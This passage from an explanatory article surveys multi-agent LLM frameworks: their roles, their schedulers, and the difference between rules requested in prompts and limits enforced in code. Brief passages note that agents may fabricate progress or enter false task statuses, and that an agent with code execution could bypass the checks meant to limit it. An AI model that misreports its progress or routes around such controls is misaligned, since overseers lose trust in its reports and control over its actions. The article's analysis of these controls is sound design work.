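# Orchestrated multi-agent LLM frameworks and the limits of central control across organisations

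## What these frameworks are and where they stand

A multi-agent framework is a software library for building teams of AI agents. One developer gives each agent a job, defines how the agents exchange messages and sets the condition for stopping. AutoGen, MetaGPT, CrewAI and AgentVerse are early examples, all from 2023. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports more than a hundred open-source agent frameworks on GitHub, though some of them are for single agents.

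Every agent is built around a language model, a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text and generates text in response to its input. A language model by itself answers once and stops. An agent adds a loop: the model plans a step towards its goal, a surrounding program carries out the step, the result goes back to the model as input, and the cycle repeats until the task is complete. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use this loop to decide whether something counts as an agent. They wrote the paper at the Gradient Institute, a research institute, for Australia's industry department. They caution that "plan" means only that the system produces outputs that would count as planning if they came from a person.

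A tool is any function outside the model that the agent can call, such as a web search, a company database or a program that runs code. An agent without tools can only produce text. An orchestrator assigns work to other agents and collects their results. It can be an ordinary program that follows fixed rules or an agent itself.

The developer has to write little code. In a demonstration that Microsoft (2026) published in February, the developer instructs one agent to write a single punchy marketing sentence and a second to give brief feedback on it. One line of code puts the writer before the reviewer, and another starts the run with a request for an eBike tagline. The library then sends each agent's text to the language model, passes the writer's sentence to the reviewer and returns both messages to the developer.

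Suppose a firm wants to buy 200 laptops and gives the job to three agents. A researcher agent finds the models on sale and their prices. An analyst agent compares them and drafts a recommendation, and a reviewer agent checks the draft before it reaches the person who signs the order. One developer in the firm sets up all three, along with an orchestrator that gives each agent its task and collects the results. The firm is the agents' principal, the party on whose behalf they act. Microsoft Research (2025) describes almost the same trio, with one agent for research, another for making the product and a third for review, as a key use of AutoGen in automating business processes.

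### The four frameworks

AutoGen came out of Microsoft Research, with co-authors at Pennsylvania State University, the University of Washington and Xidian University. Wu, Bansal and colleagues (2023) designed it so that complicated work can be carried out as a conversation between agents. The developer defines agents that can send, receive and answer messages, then programs how they converse, partly in code and partly in plain English. In the basic pairing, an "assistant" agent uses a language model to write a solution, often code. A "user proxy" agent runs the code or asks a human for comment, then returns the result, including any error messages, so that the assistant can try again. Wu and colleagues use "agent" more loosely than Reid and colleagues do, since a user proxy may be only a person or a code runner, with no language model.

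The Chinese company DeepWisdom developed MetaGPT with researchers at several universities, including King Abdullah University of Science and Technology. In *MetaGPT*, Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) modelled the framework on a software company. Five agents act as product manager, architect, project manager, engineer and quality-assurance engineer, and they work in sequence under a standard operating procedure, a fixed series of steps and required documents. They pass each other requirements documents, designs and diagrams, whereas AutoGen's agents chat. Hong and colleagues chose to have agents exchange documents because errors compound when one language model builds on details that another has invented, and they thought loose conversation made that worse.

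CrewAI began as a project of João Moura, who opened its code repository on 27 October 2023, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms. It organises agents into "crews", whose members play complementary roles. *What is crewAI?*, an IBM guide by Winland, Syed and Gutowska, compares a crew to a human work crew whose members delegate tasks and ask one another questions. CrewAI's documentation describes a second component, the "flow", as the manager of the application. The developer uses a flow to fix the steps, the branching conditions and the movement of data, and the agents in a crew work together freely within one of those steps.

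A group centred on Tsinghua University in Beijing developed AgentVerse, whose distinctive feature is that the team of agents can change between rounds. A recruiting agent reads the task and writes descriptions of the experts needed. Agents in those roles discuss what to do and then act, and an evaluation step compares the outcome with the goal. If the outcome falls short, the feedback goes back to the recruiting stage, which can assemble a different team for the next round. Hong and colleagues were already comparing MetaGPT with AgentVerse in 2023.

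### Who directs the agents and who owns them

A team's control structure describes who directs whom during a run. A central orchestrator may direct the agents, the agents may coordinate as peers, or the team may combine these arrangements. Control structure is separate from common ownership, which means that one party operates every agent and can change its instructions, tools and memory or switch it off. People tend to confuse the two, partly because "decentralised" can refer to either.

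By default, an AutoGen agent that receives a message automatically generates a reply and returns it to the sender, and the exchange continues until a termination condition ends the run. Wu and colleagues call this mechanism "decentralized" because no separate module steers the conversation. That is a fair description of the control structure, but the developer wrote both agents' instructions, chose the functions that produce their replies, gave them their tools and capped the number of automatic replies. The developer can also rewrite either agent before the next run. AutoGen also includes a group-chat manager that picks the next speaker, so a developer can move from peer control to central control without any change in ownership.

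A table by Wang and colleagues uses the vocabulary even less consistently. It describes the Swarm framework as a means to "decentralized" collaboration among agents, but the next column gives its mechanism as a centralised controller.

If the laptop firm drops its orchestrator and lets the researcher, analyst and reviewer message each other freely, the control structure changes completely. But this is a design choice inside one firm, which still owns all three agents, so if the reviewer keeps approving bad drafts, the developer can open its instructions and fix them. If the firm instead keeps its orchestrator but has the researcher request quotes from a laptop supplier's sales agent, the orchestrator still decides when the request goes out. But the sales agent works for the supplier, and nobody at the firm can read its instructions, inspect its memory or shut it down. This takes away powers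 that the developer had been relying on, perhaps without noticing.

Ownership in this sense does not extend to the language model. The agent framework that Microsoft (2026) released in April connects to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, among others, and a firm that uses those companies' services does not control the models. It does control what matters for running a team, namely which model each agent uses, what the agent reads and what it may do.

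Reid and colleagues sort deployments along this second dimension, according to what common governance binds any two agents that interact. They distinguish deployments where one organisation governs all the agents, where several organisations share agreed rules, and where there is no common authority.

### Status in late 2026

AutoGen no longer receives new features. Microsoft (2025) announced Microsoft Agent Framework on 1 October 2025. It merges AutoGen with Semantic Kernel, the company's library for connecting language models to business software. A maintenance notice appeared in AutoGen's repository the next day, according to Morph's (2026) mirror of the commit log. The last version listed in CERN's *AutoGen agents and teams library* (2025), a copy of the package's release list, is 0.7.5, from 30 September 2025.

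At launch, Microsoft wrote that the new framework "doesn't replace" the older two, but by February 2026 it was calling the framework their successor. Support for AutoGen has also decreased. In October 2025, in a statement quoted by VentureBeat, Microsoft promised continued bug fixes, security patches and stability updates. A later notice on the AutoGen page describes the project as "community managed going forward" and warns that answers to users' questions may be slow.

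AutoGen's maintenance-mode notice still allows contributions of bug fixes, security patches and better documentation, whereas archiving the repository on GitHub would make it read-only. Atlan's *What Is AutoGen?*, a guide from a data-governance vendor, still listed the project as in maintenance mode and "not abandoned" on 18 September 2026. Microsoft may or may not have archived it in the weeks since.

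Version 1.0 of Microsoft Agent Framework followed on 3 April 2026 for Python and .NET, with stable interfaces and a commitment to long-term support. It keeps the ways of arranging agents that Microsoft developed in AutoGen, including running them in sequence or in parallel, handing a task from one to another, and putting them in a group chat. It also supports Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol that lets agents find each other, delegate tasks and return results, so Microsoft already expects some agents to run outside the developer's own program.

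The 2023 paper on AutoGen is still a useful guide to the ideas, but it is out of date on the software, which Microsoft rebuilt on a new architecture well before freezing it. Microsoft (2025) presented the rebuild, version 0.4, in January 2025. Its assistant and user-proxy agents behave much as before, but new components replace the old group chat.

AG2 is a fork of AutoGen, an independent continuation of the same code. Chi Wang and Qingyun Wu, who helped create AutoGen, administer it, and Ecosyste.ms lists its maintainers as volunteers from several organisations. Atlan dates the AG2 repository to November 2024, almost a year before Microsoft stopped developing AutoGen, and quotes Wang as wanting to work "without corporate constraints". AG2 remains small, with about 4,900 GitHub stars by Atlan's count on 18 September 2026, compared with 13,600 for Microsoft Agent Framework and 61,000 for the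 frozen AutoGen. Stars are bookmarks that users rarely remove, so AutoGen's count reflects its past reputation at least as much as its present use.

CrewAI is under active development. The changelog from CrewAI (2026) lists version 1.15.15 on 11 August 2026, and Releasebot's *CrewAI Release Notes* (2026) list version 1.15.43 on 19 November. If the developers released every version in between, they averaged one every three or four days. Most of these releases are probably small. The November one corrected how the library detects whether Anthropic's Claude 5 models accept input other than text.

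The evidence on MetaGPT and AgentVerse is older and less direct. Wang and colleagues studied 1,575 agent projects on GitHub that were created or updated between 2022 and July 2025, and used them to identify ten widely used frameworks. The list includes AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, but not AgentVerse. This suggests that MetaGPT still had a following in mid-2025 and that AgentVerse had by then become mainly a research reference. However, the list reflects use and discussion, so it cannot show how actively either project is maintained at the end of 2026.

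### How far industry has taken them up

Popularity on GitHub is weak evidence that companies run teams of agents. Reid and colleagues consulted people in industry and found that, as of mid-2026, deliberate coordination between agents was rare. Organisations had many agents but mostly did not connect them.

Two kinds of deployment dominated. Companies give agents to their own staff for work that a person can review or a program can verify, such as coding, research and scheduling. They also give customers access to agents that answer queries or extract information from documents, with a narrow task and strict limits. In some customer-facing systems, a router agent reads a query and passes it to a specialist. But the router typically hands over the whole context once and then takes no further part, so often only one agent is active at a time. Reid and colleagues think this leaves little room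 for the misunderstandings that arise when agents converse.

Coding is the exception, because commercial coding agents do start worker agents, give them parts of a task in parallel and collect the results, which is orchestration in the full sense. Software's quick feedback helps, since a failing test exposes a worker's mistake early. Agents in other departments may still affect one another through a shared document, calendar or codebase, though nobody designed them as a team. Reid and colleagues had not yet seen an organisation deliberately connect agents across several business functions through explicit protocols.

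Reid and colleagues present this result as a snapshot, and it draws on a small group. They thank ten people for advice on industry practice, and the organisations they consulted included online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups. Microsoft's launch announcement of October 2025 suggests more activity. KPMG was building a multi-agent system for audit work, and BMW was using several agents to analyse data from test vehicles. But vendors choose which customers to showcase, and others in the same announcement, such as Commerzbank and Citrix, were only piloting or exploring the framework. There can be a few ambitious projects even if they are rare across industry as a whole.

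The laptop team is a realistic design but not yet a typical one. In 2026, a purchasing department would more likely give its buyer a single research agent and leave the comparing and checking to them.

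## Roles and instructions

In all four frameworks, an agent gets its job mainly from a role prompt, a set of standing instructions that the program sends to the language model along with the task. Several agents often share one model, so the role prompt may be the only difference between an analyst and a reviewer. The model usually follows the prompt, but the prompt cannot force it to.

### How each framework writes a role

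AutoGen keeps the role in the system message, a block of text that comes before the conversation. The default message for its assistant agent mainly sets out a work procedure. It tells the agent to correct its code and try again when a result contains an error, and to reply "TERMINATE" once the task is complete. Some phrases also serve as signals to the program. In a question-answering system that Wu and colleagues built, the prompt tells the assistant to write "UPDATE CONTEXT" if the documents do not contain the answer, and the other agent then fetches more documents. This happened on about 19% of the questions in their test. Wu and colleagues concede that models do not follow every instruction perfectly, and advise developers to build other mechanisms for the exceptions.

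MetaGPT defines each role with four fields: a name, a profile (in effect the job title), a goal and a list of constraints. Roles also have their own skills, so the product manager can search the web and the engineer can run code. Hong and colleagues also experimented with having every agent rewrite its own constraints before a new project, using feedback from earlier ones. In that setup, the developer no longer writes every word of the role.

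CrewAI requires three fields for each agent. According to *Agents*, a page in its current documentation, the role defines the agent's function and expertise, the goal guides its decisions, and the backstory provides "context and personality". One sample backstory gives a data scientist more than ten years of experience. The framework joins the three fields into one passage. *Chain of thought modification*, a post on CrewAI's user forum, includes a log from February 2025 with the text that one model received. The text opens with "You are WhatsApp Data Manager", followed by the backstory, the goal, and an instruction to "NEVER make up tools" that are not on the model's list.

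CrewAI's template adds text to an agent's prompt that the developer did not write. An agent without tools, for example, gets the line "I MUST use these formats, my job depends on it!" CrewAI's *Customizing Prompts* describes these additions under the heading "Production Transparency Issue", because developers may not know about them. The page also explains how to print the complete prompt and replace the default text. A developer should probably print the prompt before blaming the model for odd behaviour.

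In *AgentVerse* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2023), the recruiting agent writes the roles. The paper reproduces the recruiter's prompt, which casts the model as the leader of a group and includes the task and a question about which experts it would recruit. The format examples in the prompt are an electrical engineer, an economist and a lawyer, even when the task is a grade-school maths problem. The program then inserts each description into a reviewer's prompt after the words "You are". In the templates for conversation, maths and coding, the agent that proposes the solution gets no expert description.

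The recruiter also has less freedom than the idea of recruitment suggests. Chen and colleagues fixed the number of experts themselves, using four for coding but only two for maths, where extra reviewers tended to produce more mistaken criticism. For their Minecraft experiments, they skipped recruitment and described every agent as "an experienced Minecraft player".

Their results don't show how much recruitment helps, since even their single-agent version of AgentVerse included it. *RoleFlow* (2026) has more direct evidence from a later system that can create a missing specialist during a run. Without that ability, the system's score fell from 55.6 to 45.3 on HotpotQA and from 42.1 to 16.3 on MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require facts from several documents. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, it fell only from 95.7 to 91.3. But the teams without new specialists had only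 one or two of the starting roles, so the gain may come as much from extra agents doing extra steps as from well-chosen role descriptions.

### From request to tested code in MetaGPT

MetaGPT's standard operating procedure adds a sequence to the roles. A user types a request of a sentence or so, and five agents turn it into software:

1. The product manager writes a requirements document. It contains the product's goals, user stories (short statements of what a user wants and why), an analysis of competing products, and a pool of requirements.
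2. The architect turns this into a system design, with a list of files, the data structures, the interfaces between components and a diagram of the order in which they call one another.
3. The project manager breaks the design into a task list, with each code file as a separate task.
4. The engineer writes the code for each file, then runs and corrects it.
5. The quality-assurance (QA) engineer writes unit tests, small programs that each check one part of the code, and uses them to look for bugs.

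An agent starts only when the documents it depends on are in a message pool that all five agents share. The program therefore sets the order of work, but the content of each document depends on the model.

The worked example from Hong and colleagues begins with a request for a program that can draw an image, but the requirements document and design that follow are for a colour meter, a tool that reports the colour under the mouse pointer. The example probably combines two runs, though it still shows what the fixed format does. The requirements document lists rivals such as Color Cop and ColorZilla, with a weakness of each. The design has a heading for anything unclear, under which the architect wrote that the requirement was clear. A free-form reply could easily have skipped that question. However, requiring a test file does not ensure a good one. In the QA engineer's file, the line that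 imports the colour picker is commented out, so the tests would fail as printed.

Hong and colleagues then removed roles to find out what they contribute. They rated executability from 1, for code that does not work, to 4, for flawless code. They also counted the manual corrections the code needed, each typically covering up to three lines.

| Agents in the team | Executability (of 4) | Human revisions | Cost |
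|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 1.0 | 10 | $0.92 |
| Engineer, product manager | 2.0 | 6.5 | $1.06 |
| Engineer, product manager, architect | 2.5 | 4.0 | $1.20 |
| Engineer, product manager, project manager | 2.0 | 3.5 | $1.25 |
| All four | 4.0 | 2.5 | $1.39 |

The full team cost about 50% more than the engineer alone and produced working software, which the engineer alone had failed to do. But the figures are averages over only two tasks, with models from 2023. They also don't measure the effect of the QA engineer, because none of the five teams included one.

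A more basic problem with the comparison is that removing the architect removes the design document and a whole step of work, as well as the words "you are an architect". Hong and colleagues did not test a single agent instructed to write requirements, a design and a task list before any code, and such an agent might have done just as well.

*PublicAgent* (2025) describes a newer and larger test of the same kind, on a system that finds and analyses public data. Using 50 queries and five models, the researchers removed one agent at a time and left the orchestrator to compensate. Judges compared the resulting reports with the full system's, without knowing which was which. Reports from the system without its analysis agent lost 76–100% of the comparisons, depending on the model, and those without the data-discovery agent lost 79.5–98%. So the benefit of separate specialists was not limited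 to MetaGPT or to the models of 2023. This test has the same weakness, though, because removing an agent again also removed its step of the work.

### Whether the wording of a role matters

Role prompts look less impressive when researchers keep the same agents and change only the wording of their prompts. *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) reports a test of this kind with three open-weight models on Omni-MATH, a set of very hard maths problems. The researchers deleted the role descriptions but kept the number of agents, their order and their computing budget. All the agents gave their own final answers in at most 12% of first rounds with roles, compared with at least 84.6% without them. The planner changed most, from seldom answering the problem to nearly always doing so.

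Roles kept the agents to separate jobs but did not improve the first answer. The measured effect on behaviour is also somewhat inflated, because the prompt without roles also asked every agent for its current best answer, and an agent asked for an answer will naturally give one.

*Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) tests a role's label separately from the help that may come with it. On data-science tasks with GPT-4o-mini, a professional title brought no gain over having no role, even when combined with a plan the model wrote itself. A tool for inspecting the dataset was not enough either. Expert guidance on how to carry out the work did help. The paper's explanation is that labels "do not constrain the solution workflow". GPT-4o-mini is small and now old, so stronger models may need less guidance, but it is hard to see why they would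 benefit more from a title.

There is more research on role prompts for single models, and the results are mixed. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) found in *Principled Personas* that an expert persona usually improved performance or made no significant difference, but irrelevant details in the persona could lower performance by almost 30 percentage points. The remedies they tried worked only for the largest and most capable models. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) cites a study called PRISM, in which expert personas helped on tasks that depend on a model's training to meet human preferences but hurt performance on tasks that depend on recalling facts.

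These findings cast doubt on the value of the backstory. CrewAI's *Crafting Effective Agents* recommends biographies that include decades of experience and personal beliefs. It says that agents with specialised roles "perform significantly better", but supports this only with before-and-after examples of role prompts, not measurements. The guide also advises developers to spend 80% of their effort on designing tasks, with clear steps, inputs and expected outputs, and only 20% on defining agents. This advice fits the evidence better, so a developer who has to choose is better off writing the procedure than the biography.

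### Requests and enforced limits

However well the developer words a rule in a prompt, the model may ignore it, misinterpret it or stop following it when another message conflicts with it. The developer can enforce some rules in the surrounding program instead, by controlling which tools an agent can call and which documents it can open.

*Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a writing system that uses this second method. One agent, the Composer, drafts a text from source documents. The Corroborator compares the draft with the sources and rejects unsupported claims. The Critic must judge, without seeing the sources, whether the draft is clear and complete, because a reader who knows the evidence exists may forgive a draft that fails to present it.

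Waites limits what the Critic can read by restricting the functions it can call, rather than by prompting it not to look. Every document carries a visibility label, and agents retrieve documents through functions that each cover one label. The Critic has the functions for public documents, drafts and feedback, but not the one for source material. No instruction, mistake or argument from another agent can give it that function during a run. Waites contrasts this with human peer review, where a reviewer who has agreed not to identify an anonymous author can still search for the name.

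Even so, the barrier blocks documents but not necessarily the information in them. The Critic can open feedback that includes the Corroborator's reports, which discuss whether the sources support the draft, so it may still learn something about the sources. The program also cannot make either agent judge well. It can guarantee that a draft with a "fabricated" verdict goes back to the Composer, but the verdict comes from a model.

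The evidence that the arrangement improves documents is weak. Over 474 writing tasks, the Corroborator marked 381 of 733 documents as containing unsupported claims. Waites takes this near-even split as a sign of genuine quality control, but marking documents at random would also produce it. Waites did not compare the system with a version that had the same rules only in its prompts, and every agent ran on a Claude 4.5 model. The system also drafted the paper about itself, under Waites's direction. The project does show that hard limits on access are practical and cheap, with completed tasks costing $0.29 on average.

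Limiting what an agent can read and use does not determine what its decisions can change. Zhu (2026), in *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record*, calls the first "permission" and the second "privilege", which covers acts such as approving a document, publishing it or starting another agent. In Zhu's design, an agent can only propose such an act. A program with no language model in it carries out the act only after checking that the proposal has the right format, the agent's authority for this task covers the act and has not expired, and the necessary earlier steps are complete. Zhu does not consider a policy in a prompt to be "enforcement".

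The design exists as a prototype with small tests, and Zhu claims no general gain in performance. Zhu also states that the design assumes every important action passes through the checking program. A shared password or an overly powerful tool would let an agent bypass that program. This matters in practice for any team with an agent that can run arbitrary code, since such an agent may be able to do much of what its role prompt forbids.

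The older frameworks already contain both kinds of rule. In AutoGen, Python code can limit the number of automatic replies regardless of the system message. In CrewAI, developers set an agent's tools, its right to delegate and its maximum number of steps separately from its role, goal and backstory. By default, an agent has no tools, cannot delegate and must give its best answer after 20 steps. A backstory about ten years of Python programming does not give an agent any means of running Python. If an agent invents a tool, the program has no function to run under that name, so the agent wastes a step but gains no new power. The capitalised instruction not to make up tools therefore matters less than its emphasis suggests.

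### Role prompts for the laptop team

The firm that wants to buy 200 laptops could give its three agents the following prompts. Italics mark the parts that are only requests.

The researcher:

> *You are the researcher on a team that is buying 200 office laptops. Find at least five suitable models. For each one, list the price, warranty and delivery time, with the web page where you found them. If you cannot find a figure, write "not found" and do not guess.* You can search the web, but you cannot send messages or place orders.

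The analyst:

> *You are the analyst. Compare the models on the researcher's list and recommend one, with your reasons. Take every figure from the list.* You cannot search the web.

The reviewer:

> *You are the reviewer. Check every figure in the draft against the researcher's list. Reject the draft if any figure differs or the total is above $200,000. You can read the list and the draft, but you cannot change them.*

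Most of the text is in italics, which is typical of role prompts. The sentences in plain type describe limits that the developer has set in the program: the researcher's only tool is a search function, the analyst has no tools, and the reviewer has read-only access to two files. These limits would still hold if the developer deleted the sentences describing them, whereas deleting a sentence in italics would remove the rule itself. The plain sentences are still worth keeping because an agent that has been told its limits is less likely to waste steps on things it cannot do.

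The analyst is told to take every figure from the list and cannot search the web, but the model has probably seen laptop prices in its training data and could fill a gap from memory. No permission setting prevents that, although a program can check the figures against the list afterwards. The spending limit is easier to enforce. If the analyst has to put the unit price in a fixed field, a line of code can multiply it by 200 and stop any order above $200,000, whatever the reviewer decides. A model or a person will still have to judge whether a laptop is "suitable".

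The firm has no such control over a supplier's sales agent, but it can still enforce limits on its own side when its researcher asks one for quotes. The researcher's prompt leaves out the $200,000 ceiling, so the sales agent cannot get the researcher to reveal it as long as the researcher can't access a file that contains it.

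## Deciding which agent acts next

A role prompt describes how an agent should do its job, but not when it should start. The framework's scheduler picks which agent runs next. In some frameworks, the scheduler is a few lines of ordinary code that apply the same rule on every run. In others, a language model reads the conversation so far and chooses the next agent. AgentVerse and several newer systems combine the two.

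### Schedules written in code

CrewAI's default, the sequential process, is the simplest. The developer lists the tasks, each with an agent, and the program works down the list:

```
context = nothing
for each task in the developer's list:
    output = run the task's agent on the task and the context
    context = output
return output
```

CrewAI's *Processes* adds that a developer can specify which earlier outputs a task uses as context. The laptop firm would need that setting for its reviewer, which has to compare the analyst's draft with the researcher's original list.

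MetaGPT has no list of turns. Its rule that a role waits for its required documents sets the order instead:

```
repeat:
    for each role:
        collect new documents of the kinds this role follows
        if every document it needs has arrived:
            run the role and publish its output to the pool
```

Because each role follows only certain kinds of document, the architect can ignore whatever the quality-assurance engineer publishes. Hong and colleagues chose this design partly so that agents would not have to ask one another for information and wait for answers. The rule checks only that a document exists, so the architect starts work even if the requirements document is poor, and never starts if it is missing.

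Microsoft Agent Framework lets the developer define the order of work as a graph. The nodes, which Microsoft calls executors, can be agents, ordinary functions or smaller workflows. The edges between them carry messages, either unconditionally or only if a message passes a test. Microsoft's *Edges* also lists edges that send work from one executor to several at once or gather results from several into one.

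The program runs the graph in rounds called supersteps. Microsoft's *Workflow Builder & Execution* gives the algorithm for each round:

1. Collect all the messages that the previous superstep produced.
2. Send each message along the edges that apply to it.
3. Run every executor that received a message, all at the same time.
4. Wait until all of them finish.
5. Queue their new messages for the next superstep.

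The wait in step 4 can delay faster branches. If one branch of the graph has three quick steps and another has a single slow one, the second quick step cannot begin until the slow one ends. Microsoft's solution is to merge the quick steps into one executor. The wait also lets the program save its state between supersteps and resume from there after a crash.

Microsoft also promises that "given the same input, the workflow always executes in the same order". The code applies its routing rules consistently, but the order can still vary when language models write the messages that those rules check. In a sample that Microsoft wrote for developers moving from AutoGen, an editor agent runs only if the reviewer's message contains the word "approve". The reviewer may approve a draft on one run and ask for changes to an identical draft on the next, which would change the path through the graph. The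 test is also crude, since "I cannot approve this" would pass it.

### Schedules that depend on the conversation

AutoGen's automatic reply needs no list or graph. Every agent follows the same short procedure:

```
on receiving a message:
    if a termination condition holds: stop
    reply = generate_reply(message)
    send the reply to the sender
```

With two agents, this means they strictly alternate. To involve more, the developer can rewrite an agent's reply function so that the agent consults others before it answers. Wu and colleagues used this approach to rebuild OptiGuide, a system that answers questions about supply chains, such as what would happen if a supplier could not ship to a particular coffee roastery. A Commander agent receives the question and asks a Writer agent for code. The Commander sends the code to a Safeguard agent, runs it if the Safeguard approves it, and asks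 the Writer to interpret the result. If the Safeguard rejects the code or the code crashes, the Commander returns the problem to the Writer. The rebuild cut the core workflow from more than 430 lines of code to 100.

A running agent can also choose the next agent by calling a tool. If a developer enables delegation in CrewAI, each agent gets one tool for assigning a task to a named coworker and another for asking a coworker a question, according to CrewAI's collaboration guide. Microsoft Agent Framework has a related pattern, the handoff, which transfers control to another agent instead of only asking for its help. Microsoft's *Understand agent orchestration* recommends handoffs for escalating a case or passing it to an expert, with one agent working at a time.

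For larger groups, AutoGen offers a central chair, the GroupChatManager. It repeats three steps:

1. Select the next speaker, using a language model.
2. Collect that agent's response.
3. Broadcast the response to all the other agents.

The prompt in step 1 matters because the model has to infer from the conversation whose turn it is. Wu and colleagues tested two versions of the manager's prompt in a pilot on 12 complex tasks that they wrote by hand. One version framed the choice of speaker as role play, while the other, a task-based prompt, combined the agents' roles, the chat history and the next speaker's task. The group had an engineer, a critic, a code executor and a user proxy for human input. One task was to work out the profit from buying 200 Apple shares at their lowest price of the past 30 days and selling them at the highest, then save the answer to a file. The pilot also compared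 the two versions with a plain chat between an assistant and a user proxy.

| Arrangement | Successes, GPT-3.5 | Successes, GPT-4 | Model calls per task, GPT-3.5 | Model calls per task, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat, role-play prompt | 9 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 5.3 | 4.5 |
| Group chat, task-based prompt | 7 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Two agents | 8 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 9.9 | 6.8 |

In Wu and colleagues' figures, the role-play prompt led to more successes than the task-based prompt but also to more model calls, and neither version ever failed to stop. Wu and colleagues write that the role-play prompt led to fewer calls and fewer failures to stop than the task-based prompt, but their figures show these reductions only relative to the two-agent chat, which failed to stop on nine tasks with GPT-3.5 and three with GPT-4. At least five of the two-agent chat's eight successes with GPT-3.5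 must therefore have come from conversations that did not end properly. These failures to stop probably account for many of its extra calls.

The advantage is also only two or three more successes out of 12 tasks, which could easily be luck. The pilot is a reason to test the wording of a speaker-selection prompt, but it does not show that role play is the best wording.

CrewAI's hierarchical process gives its manager more responsibility than AutoGen's chair has. CrewAI's *Hierarchical Process* describes a cycle with these steps:

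1. The manager takes a task that has no agent assigned to it.
2. It chooses an agent according to the agents' roles, abilities and tools.
3. The agent does the work.
4. The manager reviews the output and judges whether the task is complete.

The developer can write the manager's role, goal and backstory, or just name a language model and let CrewAI create the manager. Either way, the same model assigns the work and accepts it, so a lenient manager can approve the results of its own bad assignments.

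### AgentVerse's cycle

AgentVerse fixes the stages in code and lets models decide who takes part in them. Chen and colleagues describe the cycle in the notation of a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of choosing actions one step at a time:

1. **Recruitment.** The recruiter M_r reads the goal g and produces a group of experts, M = M_r(g).
2. **Discussion.** The experts agree on a decision A.
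3. **Action.** Agents carry out A, which changes the state of the environment from s_old to s_new = T(s_old, A).
4. **Evaluation.** An evaluator compares the new state with the goal and returns feedback, r = R(s_new, g). If the goal is not met, the cycle starts again, and the recruiter now reads r as well as g.

Here r is a written criticism from an agent or a person, rather than a number as in most uses of this model. The recruiter can therefore get information on what was missing as well as how badly the group did.

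The discussion in step 2 can take two forms. In the horizontal form, each agent i contributes its own decision a_i, and a function f merges them into A = f({a_i}), for instance by summarising. In the vertical form, one agent, the solver, proposes a_0 and the others review it. The solver revises until the reviewers agree or the rounds run out, and its last revision, a_k, becomes the decision A. Chen and colleagues recommend the horizontal form for consulting and for work with several tools, where different contributions can be combined. They prefer the vertical form for maths and software, which need a single refined answer.

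One of their examples shows how the evaluation step can correct a scheduling mistake. A user wanted the rules of the 24-point game, an arithmetic puzzle, code to solve it, and some similar games. The agents divided the work, but one named Charlie overlooked the search for similar games. The evaluator detected the omission, and the group completed the search in the next round. A fixed task list with a separate entry for similar games would have avoided the problem, but somebody would have had to write that list for this request.

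### Magentic-One's ledgers

A group-chat manager that chooses one speaker at a time has no plan to compare the conversation with, so it may keep calling on the same two agents long after they have stopped making progress. In *Magentic-One*, Fourney, Bansal and colleagues (2024) addressed this by giving the orchestrator two written records, a task ledger and a progress ledger. They built the system on AutoGen at Microsoft Research. Its orchestrator directs four other agents, which browse the web, read files, write code and run it.

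In the task ledger, the orchestrator separates facts that the user gave or the team has verified, facts to look up, facts to work out, and educated guesses. The guesses let the team use information from the model's training without treating it as established. The ledger also contains a plan that assigns steps to agents, although neither the orchestrator nor the agents have to follow it exactly.

The progress ledger contains the orchestrator's answers to five questions, which it asks again before every turn. Is the request fully satisfied? Is the team repeating itself? Is it making progress? Which agent should act next, and what instruction should that agent get? The whole algorithm has an outer loop for planning and an inner loop for carrying out the plan:

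1. Write the facts and guesses into the task ledger, then write the plan.
2. Answer the five questions.
3. If the request is satisfied, review the transcript and give the final answer.
4. If the team is repeating itself or making no progress, add one to a stall counter.
5. If the counter is at two or below, send the instruction to the chosen agent and return to step 2.
6. If the counter is above two, work out what went wrong, update the facts and guesses, and write a new plan. Clear every agent's context and return to step 2.

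The counter lets the team recover from a small error, such as a web page that fails to load, without abandoning its plan. When the team replans, the agents lose their memory of the failed attempt, but the orchestrator can keep lessons from it in the task ledger. A limit on time or the number of attempts can also end the run.

When Fourney and colleagues replaced this orchestrator with a basic AutoGen group chat, performance on GAIA, a set of questions for general AI assistants, fell by 31%. The replacement removed the ledgers, planning, loop detection and explicit instructions together, so the test cannot show which matters most. The test also used GPT-4o, a 2024 model that may have relied more on planning support than current models do.

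The progress ledger still depends on a model's judgement of its own team, so an orchestrator that mistakes activity for progress never raises the counter and never replans. *MechMath Agent Team* (2026), a system for mathematical research, uses a stricter task ledger that records an identifier, description, owner and status for each task. Automated tools check that the fields are complete and that every pending task has an owner. According to the paper, this stops agents from fabricating progress in vague language. The checks should catch a task that nobody owns, but an agent could still enter a false status in the correct format.

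In *Magentic-UI* (2025), the orchestrator works out the initial plan with the user and needs the user's approval for any new plan it makes during the run.

### Both methods in one library

Microsoft Agent Framework includes Magentic-One's method under the name Magentic. Microsoft's *Agent Framework's Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) announced in July that Magentic and the library's other patterns were stable in Python and .NET. The developer supplies a manager, a set of specialists and some limits, which in the announcement's example are ten rounds, three stalls and two resets. The manager decides everything else between the request and the answer.

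The standard manager uses fixed prompts from the 2024 paper unless developers replace them. Developers can also require a person to approve or revise the plan before work begins. But Magentic-One had four specialists built for particular kinds of work, and Microsoft warns in its documentation that it is "untested how well" the pattern performs with other teams, so a developer who adopts it for purchasing or accounting can't assume it will perform well.

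Magentic is an alternative to drawing a graph, but the library builds it as an ordinary workflow, which a developer can place inside a larger graph. A manager can then decide the steps within one stage as it runs, while code fixes what comes before and after. CrewAI's flows do much the same by running a crew as a fixed step. Microsoft suggests Magentic for tasks that a developer would not trust to a hand-built pipeline, and sequential or concurrent workflows where the process "should stay deterministic".

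### The laptop purchase under code and under a model

Suppose the firm schedules its laptop team with a graph. The researcher's list goes to the analyst, and the analyst's draft goes to the reviewer. If the reviewer rejects the draft, an edge takes it back to the analyst. On this occasion, the researcher finds five suitable laptops, all of which cost more than $1,000:

1. The analyst recommends the cheapest, at $1,050.
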